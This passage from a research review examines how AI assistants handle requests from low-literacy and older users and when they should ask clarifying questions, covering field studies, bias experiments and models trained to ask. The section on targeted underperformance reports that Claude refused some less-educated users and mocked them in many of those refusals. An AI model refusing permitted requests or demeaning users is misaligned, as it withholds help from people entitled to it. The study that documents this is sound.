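Reading the value back would catch many of these errors. A phone number with one wrong digit still has ten digits and passes the rules, but the caller will often notice the mistake when she hears the number, and she doesn't need to read anything. For the pregnancy question, the agent could ask, "So four months are complete. Is that right?" to check both that it recognized the words and that it interpreted them correctly.

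FormBharo doesn't read answers back to callers. Dalmia and colleagues graded a reply as faulty if it repeated the caller's answer, presumably to keep calls short, but they write that deployment at scale would need ways to confirm or correct what the agent captured. They report no trial of read-back, so we don't know how many wrong fields it would correct. Some callers may say yes to whatever an official-sounding voice reads out.

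It also can't catch spelling errors that don't change how a name sounds. "Lakshmi" and "Laxmi" sound the same, and the FormBharo test counted either spelling as correct, but a clinic that searches its records by exact spelling could fail to find her. Asking her to spell her name won't help if she can't spell it, so it would be better to match her to an existing record by phone or identity number.

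### Six ways of asking ten questions

FormBharo's published accuracy figures were measured without real callers. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) reports on a survey of 315 women recruited in four rural Hindi-speaking districts. It measured how many questions the women answered, but not whether their answers were correct. The ten questions started with age and schooling and moved on to menstruation and contraception. Local volunteers ran the survey in six ways in November and December 2025.

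| Method | How it worked | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers | 60 | 46% |
| Web form | On-screen text with optional audio; the woman tapped an answer | 60 | 51% |
| Voice on the web | Spoken questions; the woman tapped an answer | 45 | 68% |
| Plain phone agent | Spoken questions and answers in standard Hindi | 60 | 74% |
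| Respectful phone agent | Slower, with reassurance, follow-up questions and reminders that she could skip | 45 | 83% |
| Respectful agent with local touches | The same, plus everyday forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

The 89% means that women answered an average of 8.9 of the ten questions, not that 89% of them finished. Across all six methods, only 86 of the 315 women answered the last question, which was about who mainly decides whether they will have another child.

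Maurya describes the gains as coming partly from the move from text to voice. But the paper survey was already spoken, since a volunteer read it aloud, and it did worst. Reading difficulty alone can't explain that. Embarrassment might, because the women had to tell a local volunteer about their periods and contraception, whereas the phone agents let them tell a machine. (Nobody told the women that it was a machine, which Maurya acknowledges as a limit on their informed consent.)

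The comparison between the plain and respectful agents is more relevant to interpreting answers. The plain agent accepted a reply only if it matched one of the listed options, and otherwise asked again. The respectful agent responded to a vague or hesitant reply with a clarifying question or some reassurance. That seems a better way to handle an answer that doesn't fit the form. But the respectful agent also spoke more slowly, greeted people differently and kept reminding them that they could skip, so we can't tell from the experiment which change helped. The further gain from the local touches was not statistically significant.

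Maurya didn't assign the methods at random. Each volunteer used one method with 15 women, so three or four volunteers used each method. Volunteers using the same method got similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison of so few volunteers could miss a fairly large difference in how persuasive they were.

The sample was also defined more loosely than the title suggests. Maurya defined the target group as married women without an undergraduate degree and gave no reading test, so a woman who had finished secondary school and read well would qualify. Of the participants, 38% had no formal schooling and another 44% had only primary education. Many of them probably had low literacy, but the number is unknown.

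### When a helper types or speaks

A helper can type for someone who reads and writes with difficulty, but the assistant may then misjudge who needs the answer. If a daughter types her mother's question, the spelling and vocabulary are the daughter's, so the assistant can't tell from the message that the mother can't read the reply. If the daughter writes "I have a pain in my chest" from her own account, the assistant may answer for a woman of 32 when the patient is 70. The assistant needs to know who the request is about and who will use the answer. "Is this for you or for someone else?" is worth asking when the answer depends on age, health or money, but usually not otherwise.

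Helpers also edit what they are told. A son who hears his father's ten-minute story about a missed payment may type "how to appeal benefit decision" and leave out that his father never received the letter, which could be the most important detail. The assistant could ask the son to hold out the phone so his father can tell the story himself.

Some helpers have an interest in the answer. A husband who answers Maurya's question about who decides whether to have another child isn't giving the same information his wife would. For a private matter or an important decision, the assistant should read the result back to the person it concerns, in their own language, instead of accepting the helper's "yes, that's fine".

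A good human helper has advantages over software. Dalmia and colleagues describe how frontline health workers currently enrol mothers in Indian programmes, one conversation at a time. A worker who knows the area will know the name of a clinic that a speech recogniser garbles, and can see when a mother hasn't understood. The main reason to use a phone agent is that there aren't enough workers. When the agent can't complete a call, it would make sense to pass the call to a worker instead of hanging up.

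### From rural India to richer countries

Some of these findings should also apply to adults with low literacy in countries such as the United States or France. A check for ten digits will miss a misheard digit in any language, and a person who can't read can still notice a mistake when a form is read aloud. People everywhere probably prefer a patient follow-up question to a repeat of the same question.

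The numbers won't apply elsewhere because they depend on Hindi speech recognition, on the recordings or volunteers used, and, in Maurya's survey, on questions that many women in those districts avoid discussing. The people differ too. Over a third of Maurya's sample had never been to school, while the OECD survey found that even adults in its lowest literacy band could generally understand a sentence. For many of those adults, a few written words alongside speech may work better than speech alone.

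The field studies by Maurya, Dalmia and colleagues, and Aribandi and colleagues all took place in India. Evidence on English comes mostly from experiments in which researchers imitated weak writers or told a model that the user had little education. Because no adults with low literacy took part in those experiments, they are much weaker evidence of how well AI assistants would work for such a person in Chicago or Leeds.

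### Do models answer some people worse?

The best-known of these experiments tests whether models are prejudiced against users more than whether they understand them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. The researchers put a short biography of an invented user before the multiple-choice questions. They changed the user's education, English proficiency or country of origin and kept the questions the same.

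All three models were significantly less accurate on the misconception questions when the user had little education, and also when the user was not a native English speaker. The effect was weaker on the science questions, and was not significant for GPT-4. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

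People rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the biographies in their study, mostly written by a language model, may have exaggerated the stereotypes. But assistants now keep details from past conversations, so a model may have similar information about a user who never wrote a biography.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient messages, added typos or extra spaces, changed the capitals or altered the tone, and asked four models, including GPT-4, for medical advice. When a message had typos, the models changed their advice on whether to manage at home about 7 percentage points more often than when they got the original message again. Not all of these changes were harmful, but the rate at which models wrongly told people to look after themselves rose by 1.8 percentage points with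 typos and by 4.6 when the message was all in lower case.

In a second test, with 1,333 diagnostic cases, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points. Swapping the patient's gender, in cases where it should make no difference, lowered it just as much, so the drop isn't strong evidence that typos in particular are a problem. Most of the cases came from medical exam questions, so the models may have seen the originals in training and done worse after any change. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness rather than the predictable effect of one kind of error.

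Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 maths word problems from 90% to 70%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a test much closer to an assistant's work, in which models had to recognise what a short request was for. Typos lowered the score of the most robust of the competitive models by 1.3 points and those of the others by 6.9 to 26, while lower case and missing punctuation had almost no effect. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an automated marking system gave students nearly the same scores even when up to about 30% of the characters were altered. A longer answer gives a model more words to work from than a four-word command does.

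The typos in these tests came from software that changed characters or replaced them with neighbouring keys. People who spell by ear make different mistakes. "Fone" is easier to recognise than a random scramble of "phone", but "for tablets", written to mean "four tablets", contains no misspelled word. Simulations of "low literacy" can also leave out spelling mistakes. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its low-literacy group as using simple everyday words and sometimes being vague, which would also fit many good readers.

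Dialect is separate from literacy, but tests of how models handle it have similar problems. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped 5 to 20 points when researchers converted questions into African American or Singaporean English. Those figures cover only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so any rewording that changed some answers could only lower the score. The drops across all questions were smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that most such tests use artificial text. It uses recorded conversations instead, but it examines whether models recognise and produce the dialect, not whether they answer its speakers correctly.

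Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication on 2026 models, in *MIRA*. They wrote many versions of 60 low-risk health questions, in English and Chinese, with wording that suggested either high or low health literacy. The low-literacy wording was less technical and less structured. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every version, with none of the outright refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues saw, though these questions were easier and came without biographies. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

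All five models still left out slightly more of the useful information, and gave fewer concrete next steps, when the wording suggested low health literacy. The average difference was 0.12 on a five-point scale. The best and worst models differed by 0.79, so which assistant a person uses matters far more than how they word the question. Colloquial wording by itself did not affect how much information the models left out.

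Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar pattern in writing tasks. They produced English versions of real prompts at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but prompts with poorer vocabulary or organisation got poorer writing back. Each one-point improvement in one of these qualities, on a four-point scale, raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. This suggests the parent's letter to the school will have correct spelling but may be a little less well organised than one written for a more fluent user.

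Developers can reduce the health-information gap somewhat. Xu and colleagues instructed the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone and adapt only the language. Claude's score for missing information improved by about 8% and Qwen's by about 6%, but DeepSeek's got slightly worse, so a developer would have to test the instruction on each model before relying on it.

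## Decide whether to ask, assume or act

Even a good interpretation of a request is a guess, so the assistant has to decide whether the guess is safe enough to act on. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to decide in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system, LookOut, read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the person if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

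The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The team set the borders between the three ranges using expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Opening the calendar for someone who doesn't want it is usually worse than asking a needless question, but someone who does want the calendar is better off getting it without being asked. Asking is therefore best only when the system is unsure.

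The two thresholds should change with the situation. If the person is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts. If they are in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so it should act at a lower probability. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

### The expected-cost rule

Horvitz had to allow for people who didn't want any help. Someone who says "Send Maria the picture from Sunday" clearly does, so the main choice is between acting on the best guess and asking first. A simplified version of his calculation covers this, and it needs four numbers:

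- p is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right.
- q is the chance that it will be right after asking.
- L is the cost of a wrong action.
- c is the cost of the question to the person, in time, effort and annoyance.

If the assistant acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the person pays c for certain and the assistant is still wrong with probability 1 − q, for a total of c + (1 − q)L. Asking is cheaper when

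c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to (q − p)L > c.

The assistant should ask a question when the amount the answer would improve its guess, multiplied by the harm of a wrong guess, is greater than the burden of the question.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that there is a 70% chance the owner means their sister and the picture with the cake, and that asking would raise this to 95%. Asking causes the owner 1 unit of trouble, and sending a picture to the pharmacy causes 20. Asking would then prevent 0.25 × 20 = 5 units of trouble on average, so it is worth doing. If the assistant only shows a preview, with Maria's face beside the picture and a button to send it, a wrong guess might cause just 2 units, because the owner only has to correct it. Asking before the preview would prevent 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units on average, which is less than the trouble it causes, so it isn't worth doing.

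Now suppose the owner can seldom answer, perhaps because they can't read the question on the screen or have forgotten which pictures they took. If asking raises the chance of being right only to 74%, its benefit is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which is less than the burden of asking, even though a wrong send is as bad as before.

| Situation | p | q | L | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
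| Send at once | 0.70 | 0.95 | 20 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Show a preview | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Send at once, owner can seldom answer | 0.70 | 0.74 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Both options in the last row are bad. A preview or an undo is better than either because it reduces the harm from a wrong guess without requiring the owner to explain anything. An undo might hold the message for half a minute before sending it.

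The preview's expected cost of 0.6 assumes that the owner always notices a mistake. If they notice four wrong previews out of five and approve the fifth, the expected cost rises to 0.3 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20) = 1.68, which is still much lower than 6. Asking has an expected cost of 2 for an owner who can answer questions well, so the preview is better as long as they catch at least about three-quarters of the wrong ones. Someone with poor eyesight may not catch that many on a small screen, so a spoken question would suit them better.

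Horvitz recommended "doing less", but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, for the Maria request, the assistant could open a message to her with Sunday's five pictures and let the owner tap one.

The simple rule uses a single L for every mistake, which is too crude for most requests. Sending the wrong cake picture to the right sister does little harm, but sending any family picture to the pharmacy is embarrassing. So the assistant could guess the picture and ask only about Maria. Questions are also harder on some people than others. A spoken question takes more effort if the person has to hear it three times, and it may make someone with memory problems forget the original request. Looking through messages can raise p without bothering the owner, but the rule doesn't account for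 the loss of privacy.

The assistant also needs a reasonable estimate of p. If it doesn't notice a gap in the request, it is in effect setting p to 1, and it won't ask however high L is.

### How often models ask

Language models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but when told to answer the same questions, they nearly always just answered. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

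The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came from using that label too often. All ten were older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, along with Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5.

The models were prompted to answer, which must have made clarifying questions less likely. Answering was often reasonable anyway, because a wrong guess about a film does little harm and a model can list all three actresses. An assistant can't cover every possibility this way when a user asks it to send a picture to Maria and has several contacts with that name.

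Looking things up may make an assistant less likely to ask what a person means. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. The passages seem to have signalled that the question was answerable, whether or not they settled which meaning the person intended. An assistant that finds one Maria in the contacts could make the same mistake and stop looking for others.

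A wrong guess wastes more work when the assistant does a long job before the person sees anything. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested three research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, the team first collected 176 cases in which a junior researcher had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The missing information was mostly the scope of the question, the precise technical terms or the kind of answer wanted. The team then removed such details from questions in three existing tests and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

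GPT-5.4 asked most often. When the researchers removed every kind of detail, then depending on the test, it asked in 13 to 18% of cases, stated an assumption in 8 to 33%, and didn't detect the missing details in 55 to 74%. The other two agents, smaller models trained for research, asked in at most 2% of cases. When only one kind of detail was missing, even GPT-5.4 asked less than 10% of the time.

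The reports looked as trustworthy as before, because their citations supported their claims about as often, but they answered the wrong question. In one of the three tests, GPT-5.4's score for covering what the user needed fell from 0.61 to 0.22. In one example, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score halved. A patient who left that detail out could check every citation and still miss the mistake.

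Stating an assumption didn't help in this study. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. I don't take this as evidence that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents probably do it when a question is especially unclear, as Wen and colleagues suggest, and their answers to those questions would have been poor anyway. The study also had nobody to read and correct the assumptions, and the main reason to state an assumption is to let someone correct it.

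Newer models vary widely in how reliably they ask when they should. The latest results come from an unusual field, NFTs (digital tokens that record ownership of something unique). *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on tasks in which they had to carry out a request, declare it impossible or ask the owner. Asking was right when the request left open a decision only the owner could make, such as whether to transfer a token or rent it out. To pass, a model had to ask before changing anything, apart from a few permitted preparatory steps. Ten of the 15 models passed 30% or less of the synthetic tasks that called for asking.

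But the best overall score was 0.923, which weights the three kinds of task equally. Even with perfect results on the other two kinds, the top model must have passed at least 77% of the tasks that called for a question. So some current models can recognise when to ask, at least when asking is one of three ways to finish a test task. They may not do so with everyday requests.

Whether an assistant asks or guesses depends partly on its harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and the information it receives. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses on 48 computer tasks with missing or ambiguous details. The rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. The same model might therefore check with the phone's owner in one app and guess in another.

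The kind of detail mattered too. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody replied. When a restriction was unclear or missing, agents completed almost as many tasks as usual, but compliance with the restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have allowed them to finish much of the incomplete work but would have prevented few of the violations. This is probably because an agent can usually tell when it doesn't know what to produce, but has little to alert it to a rule nobody mentioned. If the owner doesn't say that the picture must stay out of the family group chat, the assistant has no particular reason to ask about it.

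### Training models to ask

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, which does little to encourage models to express uncertainty. Instructions alone may not fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was prompted to choose at each turn between asking and answering. It did worse than random choice, asking for clarification on 41% of the clear questions but only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

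One approach is to reward a model for the information it gains by asking questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the amount by which hearing the answer raises the expected value of the best outcome. In the Maria example, this value of information is (q − p)L, the left-hand side of the rule.

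To measure it, the researchers needed requests whose missing details they already knew. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, used a language model to split each one into separate facts, and hid 1 to 15 of them. A model then rewrote the remaining facts as a short, natural request. Another model played the user and saw the full description, but answered only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden facts that description included.

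When allowed one question per hidden fact on 78 new pictures, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the facts and the untrained one recovered 28%. Without questions, they recovered 14% and 15% respectively. The training therefore improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

The training didn't teach the assistants when to stop asking questions. The researchers set the number of questions in advance and left c, the bother to the user, out of the reward. When the trained assistants could decide for themselves, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

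The researchers then tried the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average and finished in 7.3 minutes, compared with 4.9 questions and 8.9 minutes with the untrained one. The final pictures were also closer to the original. Answering questions raised the similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, so the gain nearly doubled but was still small.

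Those results are encouraging, but they would apply only partly to older and low-literacy users. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer. Someone who reads slowly or has trouble remembering a long spoken question might prefer five short ones. The participants were also native English speakers with normal or corrected vision, and they could look at the photograph throughout. They could nearly always answer, and asking works best when people can.

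Li and colleagues used separate rewards for how to ask and when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, also relies on a simulated user, this time one who knows what the question really meant. The first reward grades the question by the reply it gets. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and again with the reply deleted. The reward is based on

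log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

In one example, a user asks for a tax figure from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. If the assistant asks "Could you provide more context?", the user just repeats the request, which helps little. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" gets the year, which makes the correct figure much more likely.

The second reward depends only on whether the model asks a clarifying question. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets 0 for answering one directly. The researchers tested each reward separately on 1,952 questions about financial documents. The answer score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

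| Rewards used, besides one for a correct answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How and when | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| How only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| When only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the rise in asking, and both rewards improve the answers. But the fully trained model asks needless questions on 26% of clear requests, which is a high rate because only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. It asked much less often on general-knowledge questions from outside the training data, in 6 to 9% of cases.

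The penalty for failing to ask a needed question is also 0.3 whether the mistake would be a bad preview or a misdirected payment. The expected-cost rule suggests larger penalties for actions that people can't reverse. CIGAsk hasn't been tested with real people, and its simulated user always had the answer.

### Do people know which details matter?

An assistant that rarely asks questions depends on people to mention whatever is important. A trial led by University of Oxford researchers gives good reason to doubt that they will. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly web search. Participants had to choose a level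 of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the group without the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without the models.

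The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%, but the problem is clearly not rare.

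These people had a full description of the case. The doctors had deliberately included irrelevant details, so participants had to choose what to pass on, and many chose badly. A person with a headache can usually tell you whether it came on suddenly, but may not mention it because they don't know it matters. Then p is lower than a confident message suggests, while q can be high and L enormous. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

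Better questions would solve only part of the problem. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases. About 26 percentage points of the fall from 94.9% therefore came before the models made their suggestions, and about 34 came afterwards, when people left a correct suggestion out of their final answer.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask more questions. The participants were a cross-section of UK adults imagining an illness. Actual patients might remember their symptoms better, or might be too frightened to describe them well. Older people with several long-standing conditions have more to report, so I expect them to leave out something important at least as often as the participants did, but the trial doesn't establish that.

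The study by Bean and colleagues weakens the case for relying on simulated users. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results in each scenario had no relationship to how well real people had done in the same scenario. The test of the image assistant with 76 people is therefore more persuasive than the larger simulated tests, and CIGAsk's numbers are weak evidence of how it would perform with someone who misunderstands the question.

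People leave out useful details in less serious matters too. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, and rewrote each one to state what the original left implicit. The rewrites raised six models' scores by 8 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original wording added only 7.6 points, so searching didn't fully make up for the missing information.

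Asking the user questions might not recover all of that gain. The rewriting model could see the picture and search for names, so it sometimes supplied information the person may not have had. One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove what was left. The model described the remaining part as a metal fitting from a white hanger. This person probably couldn't have named the part, so an assistant would do better to look at the picture again than to ask.

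### Answer first or ask first

An assistant can also answer straight away and state what it assumed, as in "I've put the cake picture in a message to your sister Maria." The person gets something useful without an extra turn and doesn't have to know in advance what the assistant needs. It's often easier to spot a wrong result than to describe the right one. Many people who ask for help with a phone don't know what to try next, so an open question may leave them stuck.

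Stating an assumption works only if the person notices it. Someone who reads with difficulty is unlikely to find it in the third paragraph of a reply. In speech, it should be short and come first. If the assistant is about to act, it must give the person enough time to object. The stated assumption then works like the preview in the earlier example, and its value depends on how often the person catches a mistake.

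Covering every interpretation in one answer has a similar weakness. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. The conditions people finally listed were correct 39% of the time, only slightly better than the models' unsorted suggestions. People who don't know which symptoms matter may also find it hard to choose between several answers. For the film question, a list of three actresses is fine because the person knows which film they saw.

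Asking first protects people from acting on an answer to the wrong question, and some prefer it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which ten people tried two health assistants. One answered immediately and then asked for more information, while the other asked questions for four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second. One participant felt more confident because the assistant "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer". With only ten people, this is weak evidence of what the public wants, and it doesn't show whether asking first led to better advice. The assistants also worked less well for some other kinds of health question.

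The assistant should generally ask first when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the person can easily answer. This applies to sending messages, paying bills, deleting photos and giving advice about medicines. It should answer or act first when a mistake is easy to see and correct, as with the volume of a video or a draft letter that it will read aloud. Urgency can change the order, so if someone describes severe chest pain, the assistant should tell them to call for an ambulance before it asks anything else.

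People also differ in how much they mind being asked, so it makes sense to let them choose, as LookOut did. One person may want a check before every message, and another only before messages to someone new. The setting should affect routine choices more than rare, high-stakes ones, since a person who turns off questions because of the photo app probably isn't thinking about bank transfers.

The hardest cases are those in which a mistake would be serious and the person can't answer the assistant's question. For example, someone may ask the assistant to "pay the electric" without knowing which of two accounts the bill belongs to. The assistant could find both bills and prepare the payment, but wait to send it until the person has checked with the electricity company or someone they trust. The bill stays unpaid until then, but no money has gone to the wrong account.

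## Ask a question the person can answer

A clarifying question helps only if the person can answer it and the answer changes what the assistant does. Suppose a woman says that everything on her phone has suddenly become enormous. The assistant could ask, "Which device, operating system version and app are you using?" These are the details that people in the diary study most often left out, but she would have to answer three things at once, and she may not know what an operating system is.

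To ask a question the person can answer, an assistant has to decide what to ask about first, whether to offer options and how many, whether to speak or show them, how many questions to ask, and how to confirm the answer. The tests with older adults are small, and the larger tests use simulated users who never mishear or forget anything.

### A system that asks up to three questions

After the diary study, Sharifi and colleagues built a system that asks for missing details before it tries to solve a phone problem. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and worked in four steps:

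1. GPT-4o read the person's message and asked up to three short follow-up questions, or none if the message was complete. Its instructions ruled out overly technical questions and any that weren't essential.
2. The person answered. In the test, the researchers took these answers from the diary conversations and entered "I do not know" when a conversation didn't contain one.
3. GPT-4o rephrased the problem as a question that someone could paste into Google. If the message described several problems, it wrote a separate question for each.
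4. GPT-4o gave a single solution in short steps, with no alternatives. If it was less than 90% confident, it was supposed to say "I don't know."

In one worked example from the instructions, a woman's YouTube videos no longer turned sideways when she turned her phone or iPad. The follow-up questions were what type of phone she had and whether she had noticed the problem in other apps. She had an iPhone and didn't know about other apps. Her question was then rephrased as how to turn off Portrait Orientation Lock, the setting that keeps the picture upright. She had never mentioned a lock, so the rephrasing added a diagnosis as well as clearer wording.

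The researchers tested the system on 48 diary problems that people had already solved. A Google search with the original message found a correct solution for 35% of them, and a search with GPT-4o's rephrased question found one for 69%. GPT-4o's own solutions were also correct for 69%. OS-Atlas, a smaller model built for operating screens, was correct for only 10% when it did both the rephrasing and the solving.

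The rise from 35% to 69% reflects both clearer wording and the extra facts in the answers, and the test can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also didn't give GPT-4o the original messages without the other steps. A chatbot might have easily solved some of the problems without asking anything.

Experts judged 33 of the 48 rephrasings (69%) correct. Another 12 left out something essential or invented a detail, and three were wrong. In one of the wrong ones, the original complaint was that the window a person was working in sometimes slid off the side of the laptop screen. GPT-4o asked for the make, the operating system and the app. The answers were that the laptop was a MacBook running macOS Ventura and that the problem affected several apps, but GPT-4o's rephrased question included none of this.

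To test whether rephrasing helps the people whom older adults ask for help, the researchers showed 48 adults aged 19 to 47 pairs of original and rephrased messages. These participants said they understood 65.8% of the originals and 93.7% of the rephrased versions. But they saw only the 33 rephrasings that experts had already judged correct, so 93.7% is too high an estimate for the system as a whole. They also read each original just before its rephrased version, which may have made the rephrased version easier to follow. Nobody checked whether participants had understood correctly, and a clear rephrasing that omits a detail can still lead a helper to work on the wrong problem.

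In the last test, 34 adults aged 63 to 91 rated 82 of GPT-4o's follow-up questions. When asked whether they could answer a question, they said "yes" 79.8% of the time and "maybe" 10%. People more skilled with mobile devices found the questions easier (a correlation of 0.56). Most of the group rated their own skills highly, with a median of 62 on a scale from 14 to 70, so beginners would probably find the questions harder.

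These people rated whether they could answer the questions, but didn't have to answer them while using an assistant. The questions were about strangers' problems, so some might be easier for a person who is holding the faulty phone. Others might be harder than they were rated, since people can say they could answer a question without trying to. Even if 79.8% is right, three questions are harder to answer than one. If the chances were independent, a person would be sure of answering all three only about half the time (0.798³ ≈ 0.51).

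The same group said they could follow 81.6% of the solutions and might be able to follow another 13.1%. Sharifi and colleagues combine these figures when they call 94.7% of the solutions actionable. Here too, the group saw only solutions that experts had judged correct.

### What to ask about first

Under the expected-cost rule, the assistant should first ask about the detail that would most improve its next step. For the picture request, it should ask which Maria the owner means, and for a phone fault, it should usually ask what the person can see.

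Research on software repair offers some support for starting with the symptom. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 500 real bug reports and had a coding agent try to fix the bugs. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 shortened reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full versions. Of the six kinds of information removed, details of the error, such as a crash message, had the strongest link with success. This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

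An assistant also wastes a question if it asks for something it could look up on the person's phone or work out from earlier answers. It didn't need to ask the person who said "MacBook" which operating system they used, because nearly all MacBooks run macOS.

Tasks seem more likely to fail when an assistant asks about the wrong thing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from long office and programming tasks and let five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, question a simulated user. As judged by a language model, the models asked about the wrong thing or missed something critical in 41% of all runs that included a question and in 58% of those that failed.

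### Open questions or options

An open question lets people describe a problem the assistant hasn't thought of, but it may be too general to get a useful answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give the example "Can you provide more details?", which is easy to reply to but doesn't specify which details would help.

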